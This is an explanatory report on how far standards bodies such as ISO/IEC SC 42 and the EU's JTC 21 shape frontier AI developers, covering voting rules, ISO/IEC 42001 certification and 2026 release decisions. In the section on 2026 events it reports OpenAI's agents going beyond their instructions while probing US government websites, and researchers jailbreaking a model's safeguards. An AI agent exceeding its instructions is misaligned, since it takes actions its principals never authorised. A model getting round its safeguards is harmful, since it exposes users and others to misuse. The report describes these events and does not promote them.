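# How much influence broad international membership bodies have over frontier AI

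## What these bodies are and what would count as influence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can build them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The cost of computing power is a large part of what keeps others out. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Companies that build these models, called frontier developers, decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it.

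A much larger set of organisations writes rules and guidance for AI without building any frontier models. It includes standards bodies, United Nations agencies, industry consortia, discussion forums and open-source projects. This report calls them "broad membership bodies" because their members come from many countries and kinds of institution, and no single member owns them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and describes companies as unsure which of the many rules and frameworks to follow. The amount of activity does not show whether it changes what frontier developers do.

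### Who holds the vote

In the narrow sense, a "standard" is a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi use this sense in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts. Büthe and Mattli (2010) treat standards as instruments of governance in *Standards for global markets*, and their wider definition also includes rules from business consortia and open-source communities. The wider sense fits frontier AI better, because some of the rules that developers follow most closely come from groups with no formal standing.

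The bodies differ most in who gets to decide.

| Who decides | Bodies | What a company can do there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member states | International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Join without a vote and contribute drafts |
| National standards bodies, one per country | International Organization for Standardization (ISO); International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | Send experts through a national body |
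| Individuals | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF); the engineers' association IEEE | Pay employees to take part in their own names |
| Member organisations | World Wide Web Consortium (W3C); Linux Foundation | Join, pay dues and take a seat |
| Invited partners | Partnership on AI | Join as a partner and help write guidance that binds nobody |

Some of these bodies don't vote in the usual sense. The IETF has no formal membership and settles technical questions without counting votes. Instead, the chairs of a working group judge whether it has reached "rough consensus". On some IEEE projects, organisations vote instead of individuals. At the Linux Foundation, dues buy companies seats on boards that control budgets, but each project's maintainers usually decide what goes into the code.

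Formal voting rights are also a poor guide to who does the work on standards. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, but some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once, which lets one company shape several countries' positions. Another interviewee said large firms pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. But the interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from the formal bodies, with no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn how.

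### Why firms adopt some standards unprompted

*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) draws a distinction that helps explain OpenAI's absence. Some standards solve a coordination problem. Others deal with externalities, meaning harm that one party causes another, and the parties then face a Prisoners' Dilemma.

Railway gauge is the usual example of the first kind, an interoperability standard. Track of one width is useless to trains built for another. Suppose two builders each gain 2 if their tracks match and nothing if they don't. If one builder expects the other to choose a certain gauge, its best move is to choose the same one, so nobody has to enforce the choice. The builders may still disagree about which gauge to pick. A company that dominates a market may even prefer that other companies' products don't work with its own, because that makes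 it hard for customers to leave. But once a shared standard has taken hold, anyone who leaves it loses the benefits of compatibility.

A safety test for AI models shows how the second kind, an externality standard, works. Say, for illustration, that there are two firms, and that each test costs the firm running it 3 but is worth 2 to each firm because it reduces the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. If both firms test, each gains 4 and spends 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one tests, it loses 1 and its rival gains 2. If neither tests, both get 0. Each firm is therefore better off by 1 if it skips the test, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and end up worse off than if both had tested. A document describing a good test doesn't change these payoffs, so something else has to make skipping the test more expensive.

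Frontier developers have described their position in much the same way. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly in September 2026 that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

Abbott and Snidal distinguish another kind of externality, which arises when one country's laws affect people or firms in another. A company selling a model in forty countries would rather meet one set of safety requirements than forty. Faveri and colleagues call the remedy regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap between different countries' rules. The desire for consistent rules gives companies a selfish reason to like some safety standards, but a weak rule that applies everywhere would satisfy it as well as a strong one.

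Most AI standards fall on the externality side. Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for interoperability standards in advanced AI, because one company's model seldom needs to work with another's. Protocols that connect AI agents to outside tools and data are an important exception. Companies need some incentive other than interoperability to adopt standards for safety, fairness and risk management.

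### How a voluntary document gains force

Nearly everything these bodies publish is voluntary. A document can still come to bind a company in practice, and there are four main routes.

Technical need is the most reliable reason to follow a standard, but it applies only to interoperability standards, because a product that ignores one won't work with other products. It also favours whichever body engineers listen to, whatever its official status. Roberts and Ziosi note that ISO had little success writing standards for the internet because support went to newer organisations such as the IETF.

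The second route is through customers. A buyer can require its suppliers to hold a certificate, which an auditor issues after checking them against a standard, and a large enough buyer can change a whole supply chain this way. This works less well for frontier AI because companies in every sector use the same few models, so no single customer has the leverage that a dominant retailer has over a clothing factory. The models also change constantly, so a certificate for one version may mean little a few months later. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought it made more sense to certify the organisation than the model. ISO and IEC's management standard for AI takes that approach, and the interviewees named it as one of the few international AI standards that companies had begun to use.

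The third route is legislation. Lawmakers often lack the expertise to write detailed technical requirements, so they refer to an existing standard or ask a standards body to write one. Sometimes the law makes the standard compulsory. In the EU, following a harmonised standard is optional, but a company that does so gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance another way, which is usually more work. Legislation is probably the strongest route for externality standards, because the state supplies the incentive that companies in a Prisoners' Dilemma lack.

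Trade rules are the last route to influence. They reach companies only indirectly and look weak for frontier AI. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade asks member countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, to stop governments from using peculiar national requirements to keep out foreign products. But Article 2.4 lets a country depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. Such objectives include national security and human safety, which are the most likely grounds for a government to regulate a frontier model. Roberts and Ziosi observe that the exceptions lead to diverging standards in practice. The agreement also covers goods, and it is debatable whether a model that customers reach over the internet is one.

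### What counts as influence

A body has influence over a frontier developer if the developer builds, tests, documents or releases something differently than it would have without the body. It is hard to establish what the developer would have done otherwise. A company can earn a certificate for practices it already had. It can also help write a standard that describes what it already does, in which case the company has influenced the body. And two bodies, a regulator and an insurer may all ask for the same change at once, making it hard to tell whether any one of them was necessary.

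Good evidence of influence would be a change that closely follows the body's decision, that the company attributes to that decision, and that similar companies outside the body did not make. Evidence this complete is rare. Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset of who adopts which standards and very little public information about who drafts them. Much of the case for or against influence therefore rests on interviews and on what companies choose to disclose.

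It also matters what changes. A body might affect any of four things:

- Shared vocabulary, meaning the terms that engineers, lawyers and regulators use. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, defines basic AI concepts, including bias and fairness. Adopting a definition costs a company almost nothing, though the definition may matter a good deal if a law later borrows it.
- Internal procedures: who is responsible for a risk, how staff assess it, and what records they keep.
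- Product interfaces, such as the format in which a model exchanges data with other software, or the signals that its web crawler obeys.
- Decisions to train or release a model, including delays, restrictions and cancellations.

A change in one of these does not necessarily lead to a change in the next. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU AI Act. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which sets its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The legal requirement has clearly affected OpenAI's paperwork. To show that it also affected a model, one would need to find a test that OpenAI ran, or a release that it withheld, because of the requirement.

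### What moved release decisions in 2026

Several events in 2026 show what it looks like when something does change a decision to train or release.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government had learned of their report. The export order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no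 reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more requests that are harmless. The government allowed Mythos back for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic complied with the order, although it maintains that the danger was slight because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

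Sobhan also reported that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Conner (2026), in Lawfare, describes the resulting arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The administration calls its framework for frontier models voluntary but has not published it. Conner's open questions include whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would matter to any international body that hoped to test them.

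OpenAI made its decisions that autumn internally, though under heavy outside pressure. In late September it paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) describes this as the second such pause in three months. Days later, OpenAI was reported to have scrapped the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to safety concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Training resumed in October, and in November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training through to deployment.

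In these accounts, no broad membership body causes a decision. That is a high bar, and a body that falls well short of it can still influence records, interfaces or vocabulary. But a claim that a forum or committee "governs" frontier AI should be judged by whether that body has had an effect comparable to 19 days without a flagship product.

The Anthropic episode also exposed a gap that a standard might have filled. Anthropic complained that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), which left governments with no agreed standard for when to act. It began drafting a proposal that scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Its named partners were Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic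 may have kept the group small partly for speed, because an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months.

### Two expectations

On one reading, broad membership bodies will stay marginal. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a small number of companies make the important decisions about frontier AI, while states keep their power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves. International responses are overwhelmingly non-binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking who can stop a laboratory. Companies build and decide, while outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything in most laboratories. If power over frontier AI means controlling the chips, the models or the export licence, a body that controls none of these has little to bargain with.

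The other expectation is that these bodies will gain influence slowly, as others adopt their text. Governments, buyers and companies all need a written account of what a competent risk assessment contains, and few of them want to write it themselves. The first text available may be copied into laws, contracts and audit checklists, even long after it was written. Weak arrangements have become binding before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks and became binding by statute only later. Roberts and Ziosi defend a modest version of this view. They would have the formal bodies leave the newest technical problems to faster institutions and concentrate on well-established ones, where a process or management standard can stay useful while the models change.

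These expectations conflict less than they appear to, because the sceptics are mostly talking about release decisions and the others about procedures and vocabulary. They disagree about whether changes in procedures and vocabulary ever affect release decisions. The sceptics have underrated these bodies if a developer delays a model because it has not met a requirement that began in a committee. But if developers collect certificates for years and still test and release models as they would have anyway, the sceptics are right, even if many laws cite the standards.

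## ISO and IEC: the international AI committee and its management standard

Most formal international standards for AI come from one committee, SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. Their joint information technology committee, JTC 1, set up SC 42 in 2017. ISO listed 31 participating countries and 16 observers on SC 42 in December 2020, while Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 and 25 in 2025. One of their interviewees called AI the most diverse standards process they had taken part in.

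Companies take part through national bodies, each of which has its own committee to settle the country's position. IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia sit on the American committee, according to its official page, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### From proposal to publication

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. A history of the committee by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) shows how slowly the standard was developed. SC 42 formed an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved a project plan in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The standard came out in December 2023, 38 months after the plan was approved.

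The current procedure, in the directives of ISO/IEC (2026), has five main stages before publication:

1. Proposal. A national body or one of certain partner organisations proposes a standard, and the participating members vote on it, normally over 12 weeks. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting agree and, in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them promise experts to work on it.
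2. Drafting. A working group writes a text and revises it until the group reaches consensus. Its members act as independent experts and not as national delegates.
3. Comments. National bodies have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee's chair then judges whether there is consensus. Objectors have a right to a hearing but no veto.
4. Enquiry vote. Every national body may vote, including those outside the committee, over 12 weeks.
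5. Final vote. This takes six weeks and has the same pass mark as the enquiry vote. The committee can skip it if the draft passed the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes.

The votes and the comment period take 38 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), even if no draft has to be circulated twice. Writing the text and answering every comment take up much of the rest of the usual 18 to 36 months. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that does not reach the final vote within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

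ISO and IEC also have faster procedures. A committee's chair can drop the comment stage. If a subject is still developing, the committee can publish a Technical Specification, which needs only one eight-week vote after drafting and a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority, and a committee can also use this route to adopt a document that an outside organisation has already written. Roberts and Ziosi think these procedures are still slow compared with AI development. They also warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

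### How few votes can block a draft

To pass the enquiry vote, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes against. The second count includes votes from national bodies that don't belong to the committee. Both counts exclude abstentions and votes against that are submitted without technical comments.

If only SC 42's 45 participating members vote, 12 votes against are enough to block the draft, because a quarter of 45 is 11.25. If 15 of them abstain, only 30 votes count, and 8 votes against are enough, because a quarter of 30 is 7.5. Votes from other countries change the number needed. The table shows how many participating members it takes to block a draft if none of the 25 observers vote, and if they all vote in favour.

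| Participating members who vote | Observers in favour | Votes that count | "No" votes that block | Condition the draft fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 0 | 45 | 12 | No more than one-quarter against |
| 30 (15 abstain) | 0 | 30 | 8 | No more than one-quarter against |
| 45 | 25 | 70 | 16 | Two-thirds of participating members in favour |
| 30 (15 abstain) | 25 | 55 | 11 | Two-thirds of participating members in favour |

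Countries outside the committee can also defeat a draft by themselves. If all 45 participating members vote in favour and 16 other countries vote against, the opposition has 16 of 61 votes, or 26%, and the draft fails.

Roberts and Ziosi heard in interviews that members from the Global South often abstain because they take less part in the discussions. ISO obliges participating members to vote, but abstaining is a permitted response. If all 45 members vote for or against a draft and no outsiders vote, it needs 34 votes in favour. If 15 members abstain, it needs 23, barely half the membership. Abstentions therefore make a draft easier to pass as well as easier to block, and in both cases they give more influence to the countries that came prepared. The interviews don't show how often this has changed a result.

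The rule about technical comments has a similar effect. If a country dislikes a draft but has nobody who can write a technical objection, its "no" vote may not count.

### Chinese and Western participation

Western countries hold most of the senior posts. The American national body provides the secretariat, and the chair is also American, with a term that runs to the end of 2027. In November 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China for SC 42's five working groups. The convenors of SC 42's joint working groups with other committees came from Britain, Japan, Italy, France, South Africa, Switzerland and Australia, and none came from China.

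The editors, who control the working text of each document, were also mostly European when the committee reappointed them for 11 documents in October 2020. Britain had four, Germany and France two each, and India, Japan and China one each. Counting posts is a crude measure of influence, since the United States had none and ISO and IEC require editors to set aside their national positions.

China therefore looks like an established participant with a modest share of the posts. The larger imbalance may be between rich countries and the Global South. Roberts and Ziosi report that delegations from the Global North are far larger and more active, and that participants from North America and Europe still dominate.

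### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

To meet ISO/IEC 42001, a company must decide which of its activities the management system covers and who is responsible for them. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, choose how to deal with those risks, and keep records. It must also audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists possible controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. But the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*.

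If a developer's new model turned out to be good at helping novices carry out cyberattacks, the developer would need a procedure for assessing that risk, a person responsible for the decision and a record of what they decided to conform to the standard. The standard doesn't list tests to run or set a level of capability at which the developer must hold the model back, so a developer could follow its own procedure, release the model and still keep its certificate.

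Private audit firms, not ISO, issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the auditors. Certificates last three years, with a smaller audit every year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. SC 42 has also worked on requirements for the auditors, starting with a proposal it put to a vote in 2022.

Auditors of management systems look at a sample of a company's work. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google's quality management, issued under a different ISO standard, carries a disclaimer that sample-based certification gives no assurance about the organisation's performance. The same caution should apply to ISO/IEC 42001, whose auditors check whether a company has a working system for managing risk and don't have to establish that any particular model is safe.

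### Which frontier developers hold a certificate

Google Cloud announced its certificate in December 2024, a year after the standard came out. It now lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified. Anthropic (2025) announced its own certificate in January 2025, naming Schellman Compliance as the auditor and describing policies for how it designs, develops and deploys AI systems. However, Anthropic lists the certificate on a page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the certificate but doesn't give its scope.

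These descriptions leave it unclear whether auditors ever examine a decision to train or release a frontier model. A certificate can name models, like the one IBM obtained for the management system behind its Granite language models. But a customer may learn a good deal from a cloud service's certificate about how the company runs that service, and very little about what its research team did a year earlier.

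It is less clear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, covers security and privacy audits, including two other ISO standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* also lists several ISO certificates without mentioning it. However, a third-party tracker, StackPosture's *OpenAI*, recorded an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on the portal on 10 June 2026. OpenAI's own pages are better evidence of what it currently advertises, but given this conflict, they are not enough to conclude that it has no certificate.

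There is no public case of a test or a release that went differently because of ISO/IEC 42001. Neither Anthropic nor Google identifies a practice that it started, stopped or altered because of certification. Anthropic says that the certificate "builds on our existing work", and cites its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own framework for managing the risks of more capable models. In *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024) calls certification a significant undertaking and lists benefits for customers. The audits may well have led to clearer responsibilities or better records, but companies rarely publish that kind of detail, so their silence is weak evidence that nothing changed.

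Oracle says it took an active part in developing ISO/IEC 42001 and later obtained a certificate, so the company may have influenced the standard rather than the other way around.

ISO has influenced OpenAI more clearly through an older standard, ISO 27001, which covers information security. In *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, on the OECD's AI site, OpenAI says that its general risk-management principles are in line with ISO 27001 and with guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It combines these with considerations from its own Preparedness Framework. ISO can therefore influence the vocabulary and procedures of a developer that takes little part in SC 42, although OpenAI describes no role for ISO in setting the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

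### Four obstacles

Roberts and Ziosi have done the fullest study of whether standards bodies can do more. They interviewed a range of people, including some who write standards, some in competing institutions, and some in government and business who use the standards. They wanted this mix because people who write standards have an interest in their own organisation getting the work. The study concentrated on bias and fairness in large language models, which is a difficult subject but one researchers had studied for years. The interviewees generally thought international standards could help, but saw four obstacles.

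The most basic problem was low adoption, and interviewees described the uptake of ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception. Adoption is low partly because standards compete with guidance from industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and from government AI safety institutes. This guidance serves much the same purpose as a standard, and the organizations that publish it work faster and more closely with developers. Interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of documents, and a company can pick whichever one suits it.

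Fairness also involves disagreements about values, which standards committees are badly placed to settle because they expect members to put objections in technical terms. One ISO/IEC report deals with this by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy rather than addressing fairness directly. The law also differs between countries. Under the American four-fifths rule, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. For example, an employer that accepts 50% of male applicants must accept at least 40% of female applicants to meet the rule. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain.

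The third obstacle was the difficulty of participating. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. That is a long time for a charity, a small company or a delegation from a poorer country. Large technology companies can commit that much time, but OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were working through faster institutions instead. Consistent with this, The Straits Times (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google.

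Finally, the technology moves faster than the committees. In October 2021, for example, SC 42 agreed to put to a vote a proposal for a specification on treating unwanted bias. Its title limited it to classification and regression, the tasks of sorting cases into categories and predicting numbers. By the time the specification came out in 2024, the most prevalent advanced systems were language models, which produce open-ended text, and Roberts and Ziosi question how well it applies to them. The process took more than two years even though the document was a Technical Specification, a type meant for subjects that are still developing.

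### Leaving new questions to faster partners

Roberts and Ziosi recommend a division of labour. An ISO or IEC standard would, for instance, require a developer to evaluate its models and keep the results, while a consortium or a government institute would specify the test and could replace it every few months. Roberts and Ziosi oppose abandoning the formal standards bodies altogether, because safety standards need outside incentives and these bodies already have links to governments and certification.

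The history of ISO/IEC 42001 supports them up to a point. Work on it began before ChatGPT, and the standard was still usable in 2025 because it deals with management and leaves the choice of controls open. That openness is also why it puts so little pressure on a decision to release a model. Waiting can settle which test works best, but it may not settle questions of fairness, since British and American lawmakers may disagree about the four-fifths rule just as much in 20 years.

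MLCommons is a non-profit engineering consortium that develops benchmarks, including MLPerf for computing performance and AILuminate for safety. ISO lists it as a category A liaison to SC 42, along with the Partnership on AI and 24 other organisations. Category A liaisons can propose new standards and nominate experts to working groups, but they can't vote.

According to MLCommons, two standards on testing AI systems that recently reached the publication stage cite its benchmarks as examples. The consortium is also contributing to a standard on what makes a good benchmark, including methods for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In addition, it is helping to write guidance for ISO/IEC 42001 that would make benchmarking a continuous part of development rather than a final check. That guidance might eventually affect how certified companies test their models. So far,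 this work has produced only the citations, which do not require anyone to run the benchmarks.

The partnership also shifts power away from the 45 participating countries, which have little say in what a developer measures if a consortium chooses the test and ISO only requires that there be one. MLCommons itself repeats the saying that "standards are made by those in the room", and its benchmarks are developed outside SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi found that links with government AI safety institutes, which might offer a more public alternative, were weak.

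This is the best argument for reforming the formal bodies instead of working around them. Roberts and Ziosi think fundamental reform would be very hard and could damage the consensus procedures that give these bodies their standing. They prefer smaller changes: continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South, better training, and wider use of NIST's "zero drafts", early texts open to broad comment before a committee takes over.

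Reformers would sometimes have to choose between speed and breadth. Interviewees said that efforts to include more people had already slowed the work, because newcomers who couldn't attend regularly had reopened questions that were nearly settled. Faster procedures, in turn, can narrow participation. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority of the participating members who vote, so with 15 of 45 abstaining, 16 countries could approve a text that a company or consortium had written elsewhere. Grants and training seem the better option, since they would at least help more of the committee's members take part.

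Neither kind of reform would give developers a reason to adopt the finished standard. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees looked mainly to regulation, above all the EU's, to provide one. The European standards bodies are adopting some ISO and IEC texts directly for use with the AI Act, but in other areas the international standards fell short of what the law requires.

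## The European committee writing standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. For example, a system has to be accurate enough for its purpose, and people have to be able to oversee it. Lawmakers left the technical detail to standards, which a committee called JTC 21 is writing. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up the committee in June 2021. Their members are Europe's national standards bodies, including Britain's, which stayed after Brexit.

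### From request to cited standard

The EU has made much of its product law this way since 1985. In February 2026 the European Commission described how this works for AI, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. There are six steps:

1. Request. The Commission formally asks for standards and names the legal requirements they should cover. It sent its first request for AI in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and amended it in June 2025.
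2. Drafting. JTC 21's working groups write the text by consensus. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they don't vote or draft. Seven officials had registered as observers by early 2026.
3. Enquiry. The national bodies put the draft out for public comment and vote on it.
4. Formal Vote. The national bodies vote on the final text, which CEN and CENELEC then ratify and publish.
5. Assessment. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request. It looks, for instance, for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that other people can reproduce.
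6. Citation. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has no legal effect under the AI Act until then.

Anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry. Once a standard is cited, only the European Parliament and member states can formally object that it doesn't fully satisfy the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. It can also refuse to cite a standard, and the AI Act allows it to write "common specifications" instead. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any.

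Once the Commission has cited a standard, companies that follow it have a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have to prove that such a company broke the law. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants. Without a cited standard on human oversight, it has to argue that a recruiter can catch and reverse the software's mistakes, and a regulator may not accept the argument. Once there is a cited standard, the company can follow the relevant clauses instead, and a regulator who has doubts must prove that they are justified. An annex to each standard lists which legal requirements its clauses cover.

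This protection is valuable enough that most companies will probably use the standards. It also makes a weak standard harmful to the public. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every required step for detecting bias and still sell a system that discriminates.

### Which AI systems the request covers

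The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. All ten concern AI systems classed as "high-risk" because of how they are used. These include systems for hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product.

The standards therefore affect a frontier model only when someone uses it in a high-risk system. If a software company builds its screening tool on Google's Gemini, that company, rather than Google, normally has to show that the tool complies. Google would have the same obligations if it sold such a tool itself.

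Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. Harmonised standards could support those duties too, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, which doesn't carry a presumption of conformity.

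### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, tried to reconstruct the membership in *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. It identified 143 participants, of whom 54 came from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The other 29 fell outside these four groups. Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the participants.

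Most of these names came from LinkedIn, where the researchers searched for variants of "JTC21". They added people whom other members' posts or conference biographies described as involved. The count therefore relies largely on self-reporting, and the researchers couldn't confirm every membership, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate. The Commission, which can see the official register, put the total at more than 200, so the count missed more than a quarter of the members. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that self-reporting had skewed the results, which seems too confident because consultants have more commercial reason than civil servants to advertise this kind of work.

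In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society, especially experts in law and fundamental rights, was clearly better represented than in work on other safety rules. But a year later the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21 had started in March 2025, the results of which are on an online platform that the public can't open.

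The two estimates may differ less than they appear to. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 of the 143 people (45%) worked for neither corporations nor consultancies. If the questionnaire counted self-employed consultants as independents, moving seven of the 24 consultants into the group of 65 would make it a majority.

Headcounts are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the standards and at most five write them. Some active participants represent the public. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. But neither organisation can vote on a draft, because only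 the national delegations can.

More than half of the corporate participants worked for European companies, most of which had one representative. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, which were more likely to send several people. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. The companies named in the count don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which is consistent with what Roberts and Ziosi heard about OpenAI's absence from formal standards bodies.

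### How one company can join several delegations

As at ISO and IEC, companies take part in JTC 21 through national standards bodies, usually by paying a membership fee in a country where they have a branch. A multinational with branches in seven countries can therefore join seven national bodies and ask each to send the company's experts, while a small German company can normally do this only in Germany.

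Extra memberships can give a company influence over several national votes. They also help in the working groups, where colleagues who repeat the same argument can make it look widely shared. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously about seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and express very similar opinions. "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager," the expert said. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also remembered experts from one company defending each other's comments while representing different countries.

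Outsiders can't check these recollections against the minutes, which are confidential, but membership lists from the few national bodies that publish them offer some support. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM all have people on both the French and the British AI committees. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory also found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A delegation's head has to present the position its national committee agreed on, so Microsoft can't use those delegations to vote for whatever it wants, but the head can choose how hard to press a point.

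Large companies don't always get the standards they want. One source told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies had pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The Commission found it unsuitable because ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 wrote a new standard instead, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

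### Two missed deadlines and a faster procedure

The Commission's original deadline for the standards was April 2025. Two months earlier, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of technical detail and how they fitted together. JTC 21 missed the deadline. In June the Commission extended it to August 2025, but the committee missed that deadline too.

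The work was slow partly because the task was new. Earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with product safety, and these were the first meant to protect fundamental rights as well. It is easier to agree on how flammable a toy can be than on how much bias a hiring tool can have. Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the work because they preferred to settle the standards at ISO, but the evidence for this is weak. Delay also hurts companies that want legal certainty, unless they expect lawmakers to postpone the rules.

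In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". CEN and CENELEC would also skip the Formal Vote on any draft that passed the enquiry.

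An obvious objection is that this weakens consensus, the main reason for giving a private committee the job. Members of a working group can usually hold up a text until the group has dealt with their concerns, but under the faster procedure they can only comment on a text that other people have finished. The treatment of public comments is a larger concession. ISO and IEC skip the final vote only when a draft needs no technical changes, whereas JTC 21 would publish a successful draft and deal with the comments in the next version. A consumer group could point out a real mistake during the enquiry, and the Commission could still cite the standard with the mistake in it.

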